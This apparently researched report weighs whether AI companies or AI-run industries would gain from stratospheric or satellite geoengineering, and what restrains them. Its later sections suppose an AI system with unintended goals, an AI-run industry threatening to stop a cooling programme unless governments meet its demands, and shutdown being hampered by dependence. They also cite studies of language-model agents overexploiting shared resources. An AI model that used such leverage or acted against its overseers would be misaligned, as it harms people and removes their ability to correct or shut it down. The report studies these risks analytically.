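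Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that raising the indoor temperature by one degree saves 2–6% of cooling energy. Lowering the outdoor temperature by one degree should save a similar amount, because cooling energy depends largely on the gap between the two temperatures. If cooling uses 20% of a data centre's electricity and each degree saves 3% of that, then one degree saves 0.6% of the data centre's total electricity.

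A rough check comes from *A Complete Model for Modular Simulation of Data Centre Power Load* (2018), which simulated a data centre that used about 8% more electricity in a summer week than in a winter week. If the summer week was 15°C warmer, electricity use rose by about 0.5% per degree.

### What one degree is worth

The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use 950 in 2030. Cooling the planet by 1°C would have cut their 2025 use by 0.6%, or 2.9 terawatt-hours. At an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour, the saving would be about $0.2 billion in 2025 and about $0.4 billion in 2030.

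Smith estimates that cooling the planet by 1°C with stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would cost $18 billion a year. The AI industry could afford this, since the IEA expects the largest technology companies to invest about $700 billion in 2026. But the industry would save only about a cent for each dollar it spent. Cooling by half a degree instead would not improve this return, because the saving would fall along with the cost.

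The break-even point is the amount of electricity the industry would have to use for the saving to cover the cost:

break-even demand = cost of 1°C ÷ (electricity price × cooling share × saving per degree).

With these inputs, it is about 42,900 terawatt-hours a year, or 88 times what data centres used in 2025. It is also 1.5 times the 28,600 terawatt-hours the whole world used that year, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. If data centres' demand kept growing by 17% a year, as it did in 2025, it would reach 42,900 terawatt-hours in about 28 years.

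The table changes one input at a time, except where it says otherwise.

| Assumption | Break-even demand, terawatt-hours a year | Multiple of 2025 demand |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 42,900 | 88 |
| Cooling takes 7% of electricity | 122,000 | 252 |
| Cooling takes 30% of electricity | 28,600 | 59 |
| Each degree saves 2% of cooling energy | 64,300 | 133 |
| Each degree saves 6% of cooling energy | 21,400 | 44 |
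| Electricity costs $140 per megawatt-hour | 21,400 | 44 |
| SAI costs twice as much | 85,700 | 177 |
| 30% for cooling, 6% saved and $140 electricity together | 7,100 | 15 |
| Each megawatt saved earns $10–25 million in profit | 1,100–2,600 | 2–5 |

Even if the cooling share, the saving and the electricity price were all high, demand would have to be about four times the IEA's highest projection for 2035 (a little over 1,700 terawatt-hours) for cooling the planet to pay for an AI industry.

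The last row is very different because it values the saved electricity by the profit AI companies could make with it. Many of them cannot get as much power as they want. *Aquifer Thermal Energy Storage* cites an estimate that each extra megawatt supports $10–25 million in profit a year, whereas the electricity itself costs about $0.6 million at $70 per megawatt-hour. One degree of cooling would have freed an average of about 330 megawatts in 2025, worth $3.3–8.3 billion a year at that rate. On these figures, SAI could pay for itself in the 2030s.

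High profits per megawatt are a good reason to improve a data centre's cooling now, but they would justify cooling the planet only if the shortage of power lasted for decades. Even the rapid programme that Horton, Smith and Keith studied would take about 20 years to provide 1°C of cooling, and developing the aircraft would take most of a decade before that. If a megawatt stayed worth 16 to 40 times its price for that long, companies would build power stations instead. They would also need more chips to use the power freed by a cooler climate, and chips are scarce too.

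The calculation also treats the industry as a single buyer. A company acting alone would have to reach the break-even demand by itself, because it could not collect its rivals' savings.

### The physical value of cold

Better engineering could almost eliminate the cost of cooling, but colder surroundings would still lower the minimum energy a computer needs to erase information. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 288 kelvin (15°C). Because it is proportional to temperature, one degree of cooling lowers it by 1/288, or about 0.35%.

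Refrigerating the computer does not get around the limit. Suppose the surroundings are at temperature T and the computer is at a lower temperature C. Erasing a bit now releases only kC ln 2, but a perfect refrigerator needs work equal to (T − C)/C times the heat it removes. The total is

kC ln 2 + k(T − C) ln 2 = kT ln 2,

which is the same as before. A real refrigerator would make the total higher. Only colder surroundings reduce it, so at this limit a computer's owner would have a reason to want a colder planet that no chiller could satisfy.

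In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) apply this idea to the whole universe. Empty space is now at about 3 kelvin and will keep cooling for more than a trillion years. A civilisation that saved its energy until then could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing with it. They suggest that we see no aliens because most are waiting. They call this aestivation, the summer equivalent of hibernation.

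Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that a computer does not have to release its heat into empty space. Erasing a bit uses up order, and the universe is full of things that are not yet in balance, such as hot objects near cold ones. An advanced civilisation could exploit these imbalances at any time, so it would gain nothing by waiting while any remained. If this is right, advanced machines have less reason to seek out cold than the Landauer limit suggests.

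Even if Sandberg and colleagues are right, their argument is a better reason to leave Earth than to cool it. Space is nearly 100 times colder than Earth in absolute terms, while SAI might cool Earth by only a degree or two. But the cold of space would be hard to use. A surface at 300 kelvin (27°C) radiates about 460 watts per square metre, and one at 30 kelvin radiates only a ten-thousandth as much, so very cold computers would need enormous radiators or would have to run very slowly. *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space* (Goldman 2026) reports that engineers have not yet solved the cooling problem even for ordinary chips in orbit.

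Today's chips use so much more energy than the Landauer limit that the limit hardly affects their electricity use. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the energy needed to switch one logic gate at between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, or roughly 35,000 to 35 million times the limit. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a smaller gap, between a thousand and a million times. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could become at most about 200 times more efficient, and each switch would still use at least ten times the limit.

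Real chips do save some electricity when they are cooler, because less current leaks through their transistors. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) uses measurements from an AI server to calculate that power use rises by about 0.28% for each degree of warmer coolant. An operator can use a colder day to save on cooling or to run colder chips, but not get the full benefit of both.

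Computers that reached the Landauer limit would have less to gain from SAI than today's data centres. Each degree of cooling would save 0.35% of their electricity, compared with 0.6% today, and the break-even demand would rise to about 73,500 terawatt-hours. Computers could also avoid most of the heat that the limit requires by erasing fewer bits, since reversible calculations need not release it.

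### Cheaper ways to get the same benefit

A company that wants colder air can build somewhere colder. In the middle latitudes, moving roughly 150 km towards the pole or 150 m uphill lowers the average temperature by about 1°C. *Environmental footprints of the data center service sector in Sweden* notes that outdoor air below 20.2°C can cool servers without a chiller, and much of Sweden is below that for most of the year.

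ITPro's *Most data centers are built in unsuitable climates* reports that about 10% of data centres are in regions hotter than the recommended range for servers, including every data centre in 21 countries. Companies also have to consider land, power supplies, fibre-optic cables and distance from users when they choose a site. If they will accept a much hotter site for these reasons, one degree of cooling is probably not worth much to them.

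Deep seawater and groundwater are another option. They stay cool through the summer, so pumping them through a heat exchanger can replace much of a chiller's work. This is practical only near a suitable supply, and the warmed water can harm local wildlife.

Data centres can often save far more electricity by changing their cooling systems than they would from a cooler climate. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) simulated a data centre in hot, humid Tampa, Florida. Replacing air cooling with warm-water cooling, and removing the chiller from the liquid loop, cut the electricity used for cooling and other overheads by 65%. One degree of cooling from SAI would cut cooling energy by about 3%.

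Warm water works as a coolant because chips can tolerate it. Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips accept water at up to 45°C. Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate that, at this temperature, dry coolers alone could provide the cooling for at least 99.5% of the year on 77% of the world's land. At 49°C they could do so in every climate zone, although Abu Dhabi would need 50°C. Once the chiller is off all year, colder weather saves almost nothing on cooling. The operator instead pays for about 4% more electricity with water at 45°C than at 30°C, because warmer chips leak more current, though better chip designs might reduce this.

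Building data centres further apart could make the air around them about a degree cooler. Researchers from Arizona State University measured the air around four data centres near Phoenix and found it was 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer on average downwind than upwind, according to Pulse 2.0's *Data Centers Can Raise Nearby Temperatures By Up To 4 Degrees*.

Reliability might matter more to operators than the electricity bill. *Heat waves and drought imperil data center operations, report says* (Frank, 2026) describes an analysis that found 54% of data centres are in places facing extreme heat or drought, which could force them to shut down. Warming may also reduce the hours when outdoor air can cool servers directly, according to research led by Christina Karamperidou and summarised in the University of Hawaiʻi's *Rising heat, humidity threatens cheaper AI data center cooling methods*.

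Both findings give the industry some interest in a stable climate. But a cooler planet would not prevent equipment from breaking. In *Thermal contradictions of electronic capital*, Chamayou describes how a cooling failure at an Illinois data centre halted trading in oil, gold, share-index and other futures at CME Group, a large derivatives exchange. The failure happened in late November, so hot weather was unlikely to be the cause. A spare chiller would protect against both a breakdown and a heatwave.

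### The cost to solar power

SAI would also reduce the output of solar panels. The simple formula for waste heat implies that cooling the planet by 1°C would require cutting the sunlight the Earth absorbs by about 1.4%. In practice a smaller cut would be enough, because colder air holds less water vapour, so 1% is a reasonable round figure for the loss.

*Data Centers Drove Half Of All Growth In US Electricity Use* reports IEA data showing that the world's solar output grew by 600 terawatt-hours in 2025. A 1% loss on that growth alone would be 6 terawatt-hours, twice what data centres would have saved on cooling.

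Some of the loss would fall on the AI industry. Solar panels produce roughly 0.35% more electricity for each degree they cool, so the net loss would be about 0.65%. An industry that ran entirely on solar power would lose about as much electricity as the 0.6% it saved on cooling, however large it grew, so it would have no net savings to pay for the aircraft. Panels that use lenses or mirrors to concentrate direct sunlight would lose more, because the particles scatter some of that light. Nuclear or fusion power would avoid these losses.

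### Cancelling the industry's own heat

The motive becomes much stronger if industry grows so large that its waste heat warms the planet. At 100 times today's energy use, waste heat would add about 3.7 watts per square metre. Cancelling it would mean reflecting about 1.6% of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs. At Smith's $18 billion per degree, preventing the resulting 1.1°C of warming would cost about $20 billion a year. Some studies assume a higher cost for each watt per square metre, which would raise the total to $170–185 billion a year.

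If a tenth of this energy ran computers, they would use about 1.7 million terawatt-hours a year. Preventing 1.1°C of warming would save 0.66% of that, worth about $770 billion at $70 per megawatt-hour, or about 39 times the lower cost and just over four times the higher one. If every data centre had stopped using chillers and gained only from lower leakage, the saving would be about $360 billion, still 18 times the lower cost and about twice the higher one.

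These figures depend heavily on the price of electricity. An economy with 100 times as much energy might well have much cheaper power. At $7 per megawatt-hour, the larger saving would fall to $77 billion, which is about four times the lower cost but less than half the higher one. Sulphur might also work less well than these cost estimates assume. With water vapour and other feedbacks, this much heat could warm the planet by about 3°C, about as much as doubling carbon dioxide would. Cancelling that warming would take around 30 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, more than the amount at which sulphate starts to lose efficiency.

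An AI industry's energy source affects both what it would gain from SAI and what it would lose. An industry that ran on solar panels over dark ground would have little heat to cancel, and it would have a reason to object to SAI, which would reduce the sunlight reaching its panels. An AI industry is therefore most likely to want SAI if it is very large and runs on nuclear fission or fusion.

Such an industry might cool the planet by more than its own waste heat warms it. If preventing a degree of warming saves the industry more than it costs, cooling the planet to a degree below today's temperature could too, because the computers benefit in the same way. The industry would then be a free driver. In the central estimate, this could happen when data centres used 42,900 terawatt-hours a year, about a quarter of all the energy people use today. Their waste heat would still be only about 0.01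 watts per square metre. But an industry of that size would have an even larger incentive to replace its chillers, which would remove most of its reason to cool the planet.

The industry could also tolerate the heat. At about 1,100 times today's energy use, waste heat would have warmed the planet by 12°C and made large regions uninhabitable for people. Data centres could let their coolant get 12°C warmer too, which would increase their computers' electricity use by about 3.4% if the measured rise in chip power continued at higher temperatures. An industry that considered only its electricity bill would probably run its machines hotter rather than pay to cool the planet for people.

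## Do the restraints on states also bind AI companies and AI systems?

The electricity AI companies would save on a cooler planet gives them almost no reason to cool it today. But a company's founder might want a cooler planet for other reasons, and an AI system might develop goals its makers never intended, so it matters whether anyone could stop them.

A state that tried to cool the planet on its own would need specialised aircraft, suitable airbases and the tolerance of more powerful governments, and it would risk retaliation and public anger. Hardly anyone has published on whether the same obstacles would stop an AI company or an AI-run industry, so the judgements in this table are this report's own.

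| Restraint | An AI company today | An industry with automated factories | Several competing AI-run industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised aircraft | Strong, because manufacturers answer to governments | Weak once it can build its own engines | Weak, and more actors could build a fleet |
| Airbases | Strong | Moderate while governments control the land | Weaker, because a country might host one to gain an advantage |
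| Dependence on governments | Strong, unless its own government approves | Weakens as governments come to need its output | Weak if industries can move to the most lenient country |
| Retaliation | Strong, because courts can seize its assets | Moderate, because punishing it would also hurt the economy | Uncertain, because rivals might restrain each other or escalate |
| Public opinion | Moderate | Weak if it sells mainly to other automated firms | Weak |

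A company is easier to restrain than a superpower because it has no army. The obstacles would weaken at different speeds as industry learned to make its own equipment.

### Aircraft and airbases

The largest AI companies could afford solar geoengineering, but they would have to buy the aircraft from manufacturers. Horton, Smith and Keith think manufacturers would not build these aircraft without approval from their own governments.

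SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is a partial exception. It builds its own vehicles and engines, and Goldman reported in February 2026 that Musk planned to merge it with xAI, his AI company. Rockets are badly suited to spreading sulphur because they cross the stratosphere in about a minute, and high-altitude jets need different engines. SpaceX would still be much closer to having its own fleet than a company that makes only software.

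An industry with automated factories could overcome this obstacle. Airbus and Boeing together deliver more than a thousand airliners a year, so a much larger industry could easily build a few hundred aircraft. Developing a new airframe and engine would take longer than producing them. AI systems might speed up the design, but prototypes would still need test flights, which would probably give governments some warning.

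Airbases are harder to replace because they need land, and almost all the suitable land belongs to some state. A poor country might host one for a generous rent, but it would then share the punishment. Satellites need no host country once they are in orbit, and the closest real case of an AI company proposing to change the climate involves satellites.

### What Musk has said and what SpaceX has applied for

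On 3 November 2025, Elon Musk posted on X that a large constellation of AI satellites could prevent global warming by making "tiny adjustments" to how much sunlight reaches the Earth (Lee, 2025, *Musk proposes “blocking sunlight with satellites to stop global warming”*). When someone asked how it could do this without destabilising the climate or starting a conflict over who controlled it, Musk replied "Yes" and added that small adjustments could also prevent global cooling (Landymore, *Elon Musk Announces Plan to Control Climate*).

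Musk went further in August 2026. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Warns Clean Energy Alone Won't Stop Earth's Climate Crisis* (2026) reports that he proposed sending "sentient satellites" to Lagrange points, where gravity lets a satellite keep pace with the Earth. The point useful for shade is about 1.5 million km from Earth, towards the Sun. Electromagnetic catapults on the Moon would launch the satellites, and Musk suggested the system could deal with global warming for about a billion years. It is unclear from the reported posts whether people or the satellites would choose the temperature.

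On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. In passages quoted by Fortune (2026), the company said it wanted to meet the growth in data demand caused by AI, and called the system a first step towards a civilisation that can use the Sun's full power.

The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) summarises SpaceX's request for satellites that would orbit at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km and communicate mainly by laser. It does not mention adjusting sunlight. SpaceX's reply to objectors, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), also gives the purpose as AI computing. Its sample layout has 998,240 satellites at altitudes of 686 to 1,002 km, far from any Lagrange point.

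The FCC approved SpaceX's application on 25 November 2026. The company had asked to be exempt from deployment deadlines, but *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) reports that SpaceX must launch the first satellite by November 2033, half by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040.

The hardware is far behind the plans. Starship, the rocket that would carry the satellites, was still making test flights in November 2026. SpaceX warned investors that its orbital computing plans were unproven and might never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited by Satellite Today (2026). SpaceX launched just over 10,000 Starlink internet satellites between May 2019 and March 2026, or about 1,500 a year. If it left the second half of the constellation until the last two years, it would have to launch 250,000 a year.

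Amazon, a competitor, told the FCC that SpaceX would need "centuries" to finish. At the average Starlink rate, it would take more than 600 years. Starship should carry much more per flight, so the past rate is probably a poor guide, but SpaceX would still need to increase it enormously.

### How much sunlight a million satellites would block

Even the complete constellation would barely affect the climate. Suppose each satellite had an area of 1,000 square metres, so that together they covered 1,000 square kilometres. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of about 127.5 million square kilometres. The share of sunlight they could block is therefore

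1,000 ÷ 127,500,000 = 0.0008%.

Offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide would mean blocking 1.6% to 2% of sunlight, depending on the climate model. That is 2,000 to 2,500 times as much as a million satellites would block. If blocking 1% cools the planet by about 1°C, the satellites would cool it by less than a thousandth of a degree.

The calculation overestimates how much the satellites would shade the Earth because it assumes that every one is always between the Earth and the Sun. If they were evenly spread around the planet at these heights, only about a quarter would be in that position at any moment. SpaceX's sample layout also puts half of them in near-polar orbits that keep a fixed angle to the Sun. If those orbits followed the line between day and night, which gives almost constant sunlight, their satellites would cast almost no shade on the Earth.

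The assumed satellite area could be too small, because Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives a length of 70 to 75 metres but no width. Even if the satellites were 75-metre squares, they would need to block several hundred times more sunlight to offset doubled carbon dioxide.

An effective sunshade near the Lagrange point would need an area of at least 2 million square kilometres, about the size of Mexico, or 2 billion satellites of 1,000 square metres each. If it were made of plain reflective film at 10 grams per square metre, it would weigh about 20 million tonnes. SpaceX says Starship could eventually put "millions of tons" into orbit each year, so launching the film might take several years, and it would then have to travel much further to reach the Lagrange point. Satellites carrying computers would weigh far more, which may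 be why Musk's plans include a factory on the Moon.

An orbital AI industry would have to be very large before it shaded the planet much by accident. If the panels turned 30% of sunlight into electricity, a million satellites would supply about 400 gigawatts, seven times the average power that data centres used in 2025. Two million square kilometres of panels would supply more than 40 times all the energy people use today, and even an industry that large could put its panels where their shadows would miss the Earth.

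Launches and re-entries are a more immediate concern. Semblen's *FCC Approves SpaceX 1 Million-Satellite Constellation* (2026) cites an estimate from University College London that their emissions could rise 70- to 150-fold. Satellites burn up when they re-enter, leaving metal particles such as alumina in the upper atmosphere. SpaceX points to European studies that found the effect negligible, but the FCC had relied on those studies when it approved a much smaller constellation. The company promises to start with far fewer satellites than the maximum and measure the effects as it expands.

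### Dependence on a home government

SpaceX needed the US government's formal approval. The Federal Communications Commission granted it in just under ten months, although Amazon, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had all asked the commission to refuse.

Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026) quotes the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, saying that SpaceX's constellation and competing ones would "extend America's lead in Super Intelligence". A government that sees a project as part of a race with China may help the company instead of restraining it.

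SpaceX also argued that US environmental review law does not apply to satellites in space, because they operate outside US jurisdiction. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews the effects of launches separately. A company planning a sunshade could make the same argument and apply for launches a few at a time, leaving opponents no obvious moment to object.

The case is only a loose precedent because data-centre satellites are not meant to change the climate. An application to dim the Sun would attract far more opposition, and foreign governments would treat it as a diplomatic matter. If the American government opposed it, the FAA could refuse to license the launches. A company's home government therefore constrains it more today than the rest of the world does. If a superpower supported the company, other countries would have to confront that superpower, which may be a free driver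 itself.

Governments can also come to depend on companies. *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026) quotes The Independent's report that Musk already controls two-thirds of active satellites. A government that relied on those satellites for communications or defence would harm itself by shutting the company down, although it could threaten to take the company over.

An AI-run industry could quickly gain more power of this kind. If it started at 1% of a country's economy and doubled every year while the rest stayed the same size, it would produce half of the country's output in less than seven years. By then the government might depend on it for tax revenue, weapons and electricity. Limits on its power would be much easier to impose while it was still small.

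### Retaliation

Governments can punish a company without going to war. Its home government can freeze its accounts, arrest its managers and cut off its electricity, and foreign governments can ban its products. Even a mild threat can deter a company that has little to gain. One degree of cooling would save the whole data-centre industry only about $0.4 billion in 2030. A fine of 1% of sales would cost a company with $100 billion in sales $1 billion, more than twice that saving.

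A state whose people are dying of heat might accept ruinous sanctions, but an AI company acting for profit would probably give up much sooner. A founder who wanted to save the world, or to be famous for doing so, would be harder to deter with fines, but shareholders and courts could still intervene.

AI systems would be harder to threaten. Prison would not deter a system, and copies of it might run in several countries. It would still need chips, power and repairs, so governments could threaten its hardware, but this would deter it only if losing the hardware would hinder its goals. Police could not reach data centres in orbit, though these would need replacement hardware from Earth until factories in space could make it.

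An AI-run industry that already operated a large cooling programme could also threaten to stop it unless governments met its demands. A state that stopped its flights would suffer from termination shock along with everyone else, which gives it a reason to continue. Machines that tolerate heat would be harmed much less than people, so the threat would be more credible from an AI-run industry than from a state.

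A sunshade would make this worse. Sulphate lingers after the last flight, which gives other countries some time to start their own flights, but satellites that turned edge-on to the Sun would let the full sunlight through at once. Countries that wanted protection would need to have aircraft and sulphur ready before they came to depend on the shade.

### Public opinion

Public objections have changed SpaceX's plans but not stopped them. After astronomers complained, SpaceX set a goal of making the satellites too faint to see with the naked eye and promised to coordinate with observatories. These concessions did not address the objection to having a million satellites at all.

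AI leaders can also try to win public support for geoengineering. In his letter *How to Cool a Warming Planet*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng argues that emission cuts alone can no longer plausibly limit warming to 1.5°C, and that SAI would be less risky than letting warming continue. He worked with climate scientists on an online simulator that lets people explore SAI's effects. Musk doesn't say in his posts who should decide whether and how to use SAI, while Ng hopes a global governance structure would make that choice collectively. Ng also says the aircraft fleet is still a difficult engineering problem.

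Ng suggests starting with small experiments that would cool the planet by much less than 0.1°C and be easy to stop. Such experiments could still be large by the standards of today's research, since even 0.01°C of cooling would take about 18 flights a day. Ng also reports almost uniformly positive reactions from several hundred people at events in Davos, but the business and government leaders who go there are not typical of the public.

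Advocacy like Ng's is a legitimate way for people in AI to influence climate policy. It could also be more effective than acting alone, since a company that persuaded a superpower to deploy SAI would not need aircraft or bases of its own. Advocacy becomes riskier if a company quietly promotes its own interests through AI products that millions of people ask for advice.

Public opinion would have less effect on an industry that sold mostly to other automated firms, because it would lose little revenue to boycotts and have few employees who could refuse to work. People could still influence it through elections if their governments could enforce the law.

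### When AI-run industries compete

The more industries that could act, the more likely it would be that one of them wanted an extreme climate. Suppose each industry's preferred cooling is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 3°C. If n industries can act, the highest preference among them will average 3n/(n + 1) degrees, which is 1.5°C for one industry, 2°C for two and 2.7°C for ten. The average preference stays at 1.5°C, but free driving would move the temperature closer to the extreme.

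Most real industries might want no cooling, and those that relied on ground-based solar panels might help governments stop a rival from dimming sunlight. Competition is more worrying for waste heat, which is a free-rider problem.

Experiments with language models offer a little evidence about whether AI systems would restrain themselves. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five AI agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch and then discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tonnes remain. Each agent could therefore catch 10 tonnes a month indefinitely.

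Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this and two similar problems. Even the best model kept the resource going for the full 12 months in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when they could talk to each other and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

In this design, one agent can also ruin the fishery even when the other four are careful. Suppose those four always take only a fair share of the sustainable catch, while the fifth takes 30 tonnes whenever it can. The stock falls from 100 tonnes to 60 after the first month and 12 after the second, and the fifth agent can empty the lake in the third. The other four would have to punish or exclude it to save the fishery.

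*Corrupted by Reasoning*, a 2025 study by Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, let language-model agents contribute to a shared fund and pay to reward or penalise one another. Some conventional models kept contributions high, but reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series cooperated much less. Better reasoning may therefore help a system identify the advantage of letting others contribute.

These games are only weak evidence about how industry would behave. The models were far less capable than today's, and changing the prompt could change their behavior. The agents also had no owners demanding profits and no rivals that could drive them out of business. Both games concern free riding, so they are more relevant to industries that heat the planet together than to a single industry that sets the temperature for everyone.

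### A gamble taken for everyone

In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) compares cooling the planet with building advanced AI because both present a "great downside dilemma". This is a choice about whether to use a technology that would greatly improve human life if it worked but might end civilisation if it failed.

For stratospheric geoengineering, Baum's worst case is a double catastrophe, in which a war or pandemic stops the flights and termination shock hits people who are already struggling. Baum cites estimates that the chance of nuclear war is 0.1% to 1% a year, and concludes that war is virtually certain over hundreds or thousands of years. At those rates, the chance of at least one war is 10% to 63% over a century and 39% to 99% over 500 years.

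For advanced AI, the danger is a system that kills everyone while pursuing a badly chosen goal. Baum imagines a system with a 50% chance of doing this, in a world where humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from other causes if nobody builds it. If the system would remove those other dangers, launching it would lower the risk of extinction. People in desperate circumstances have more reason to accept such a gamble, so Baum recommends reducing emissions and poverty.

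Baum asks what civilisation as a whole should do, but one actor might make the choice for everyone. If a technology had a 20% chance of destroying civilisation, a government that expected a 60% chance of ruin without it might use it, while countries facing a 5% chance would much rather wait. The most desperate actor would then set everyone's level of risk, just as a free driver sets the temperature. A company that expected to lose a race to build advanced AI might take the same kind of gamble, even if waiting risked only bankruptcy.

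The materials each technology needs affect how easily governments could prevent this. Baum wrote in 2014 that advanced AI, unlike nuclear weapons, would need no exotic materials and could run on any sufficiently powerful computer. The largest AI systems now need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so governments can restrict the supply of chips much as they could restrict aircraft engines. This would work less well if AI-run factories became able to make their own chips.

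If AI systems ran the cooling programme and people discovered that the systems were dangerous, they would want to shut them down, but doing so could stop the flights and cause termination shock. Baum discusses a similar choice from the film *Transcendence*, in which people must give up the internet to shut down an AI. Governments could reduce this danger by keeping aircraft, crews and control software that could continue the programme without the AI systems.
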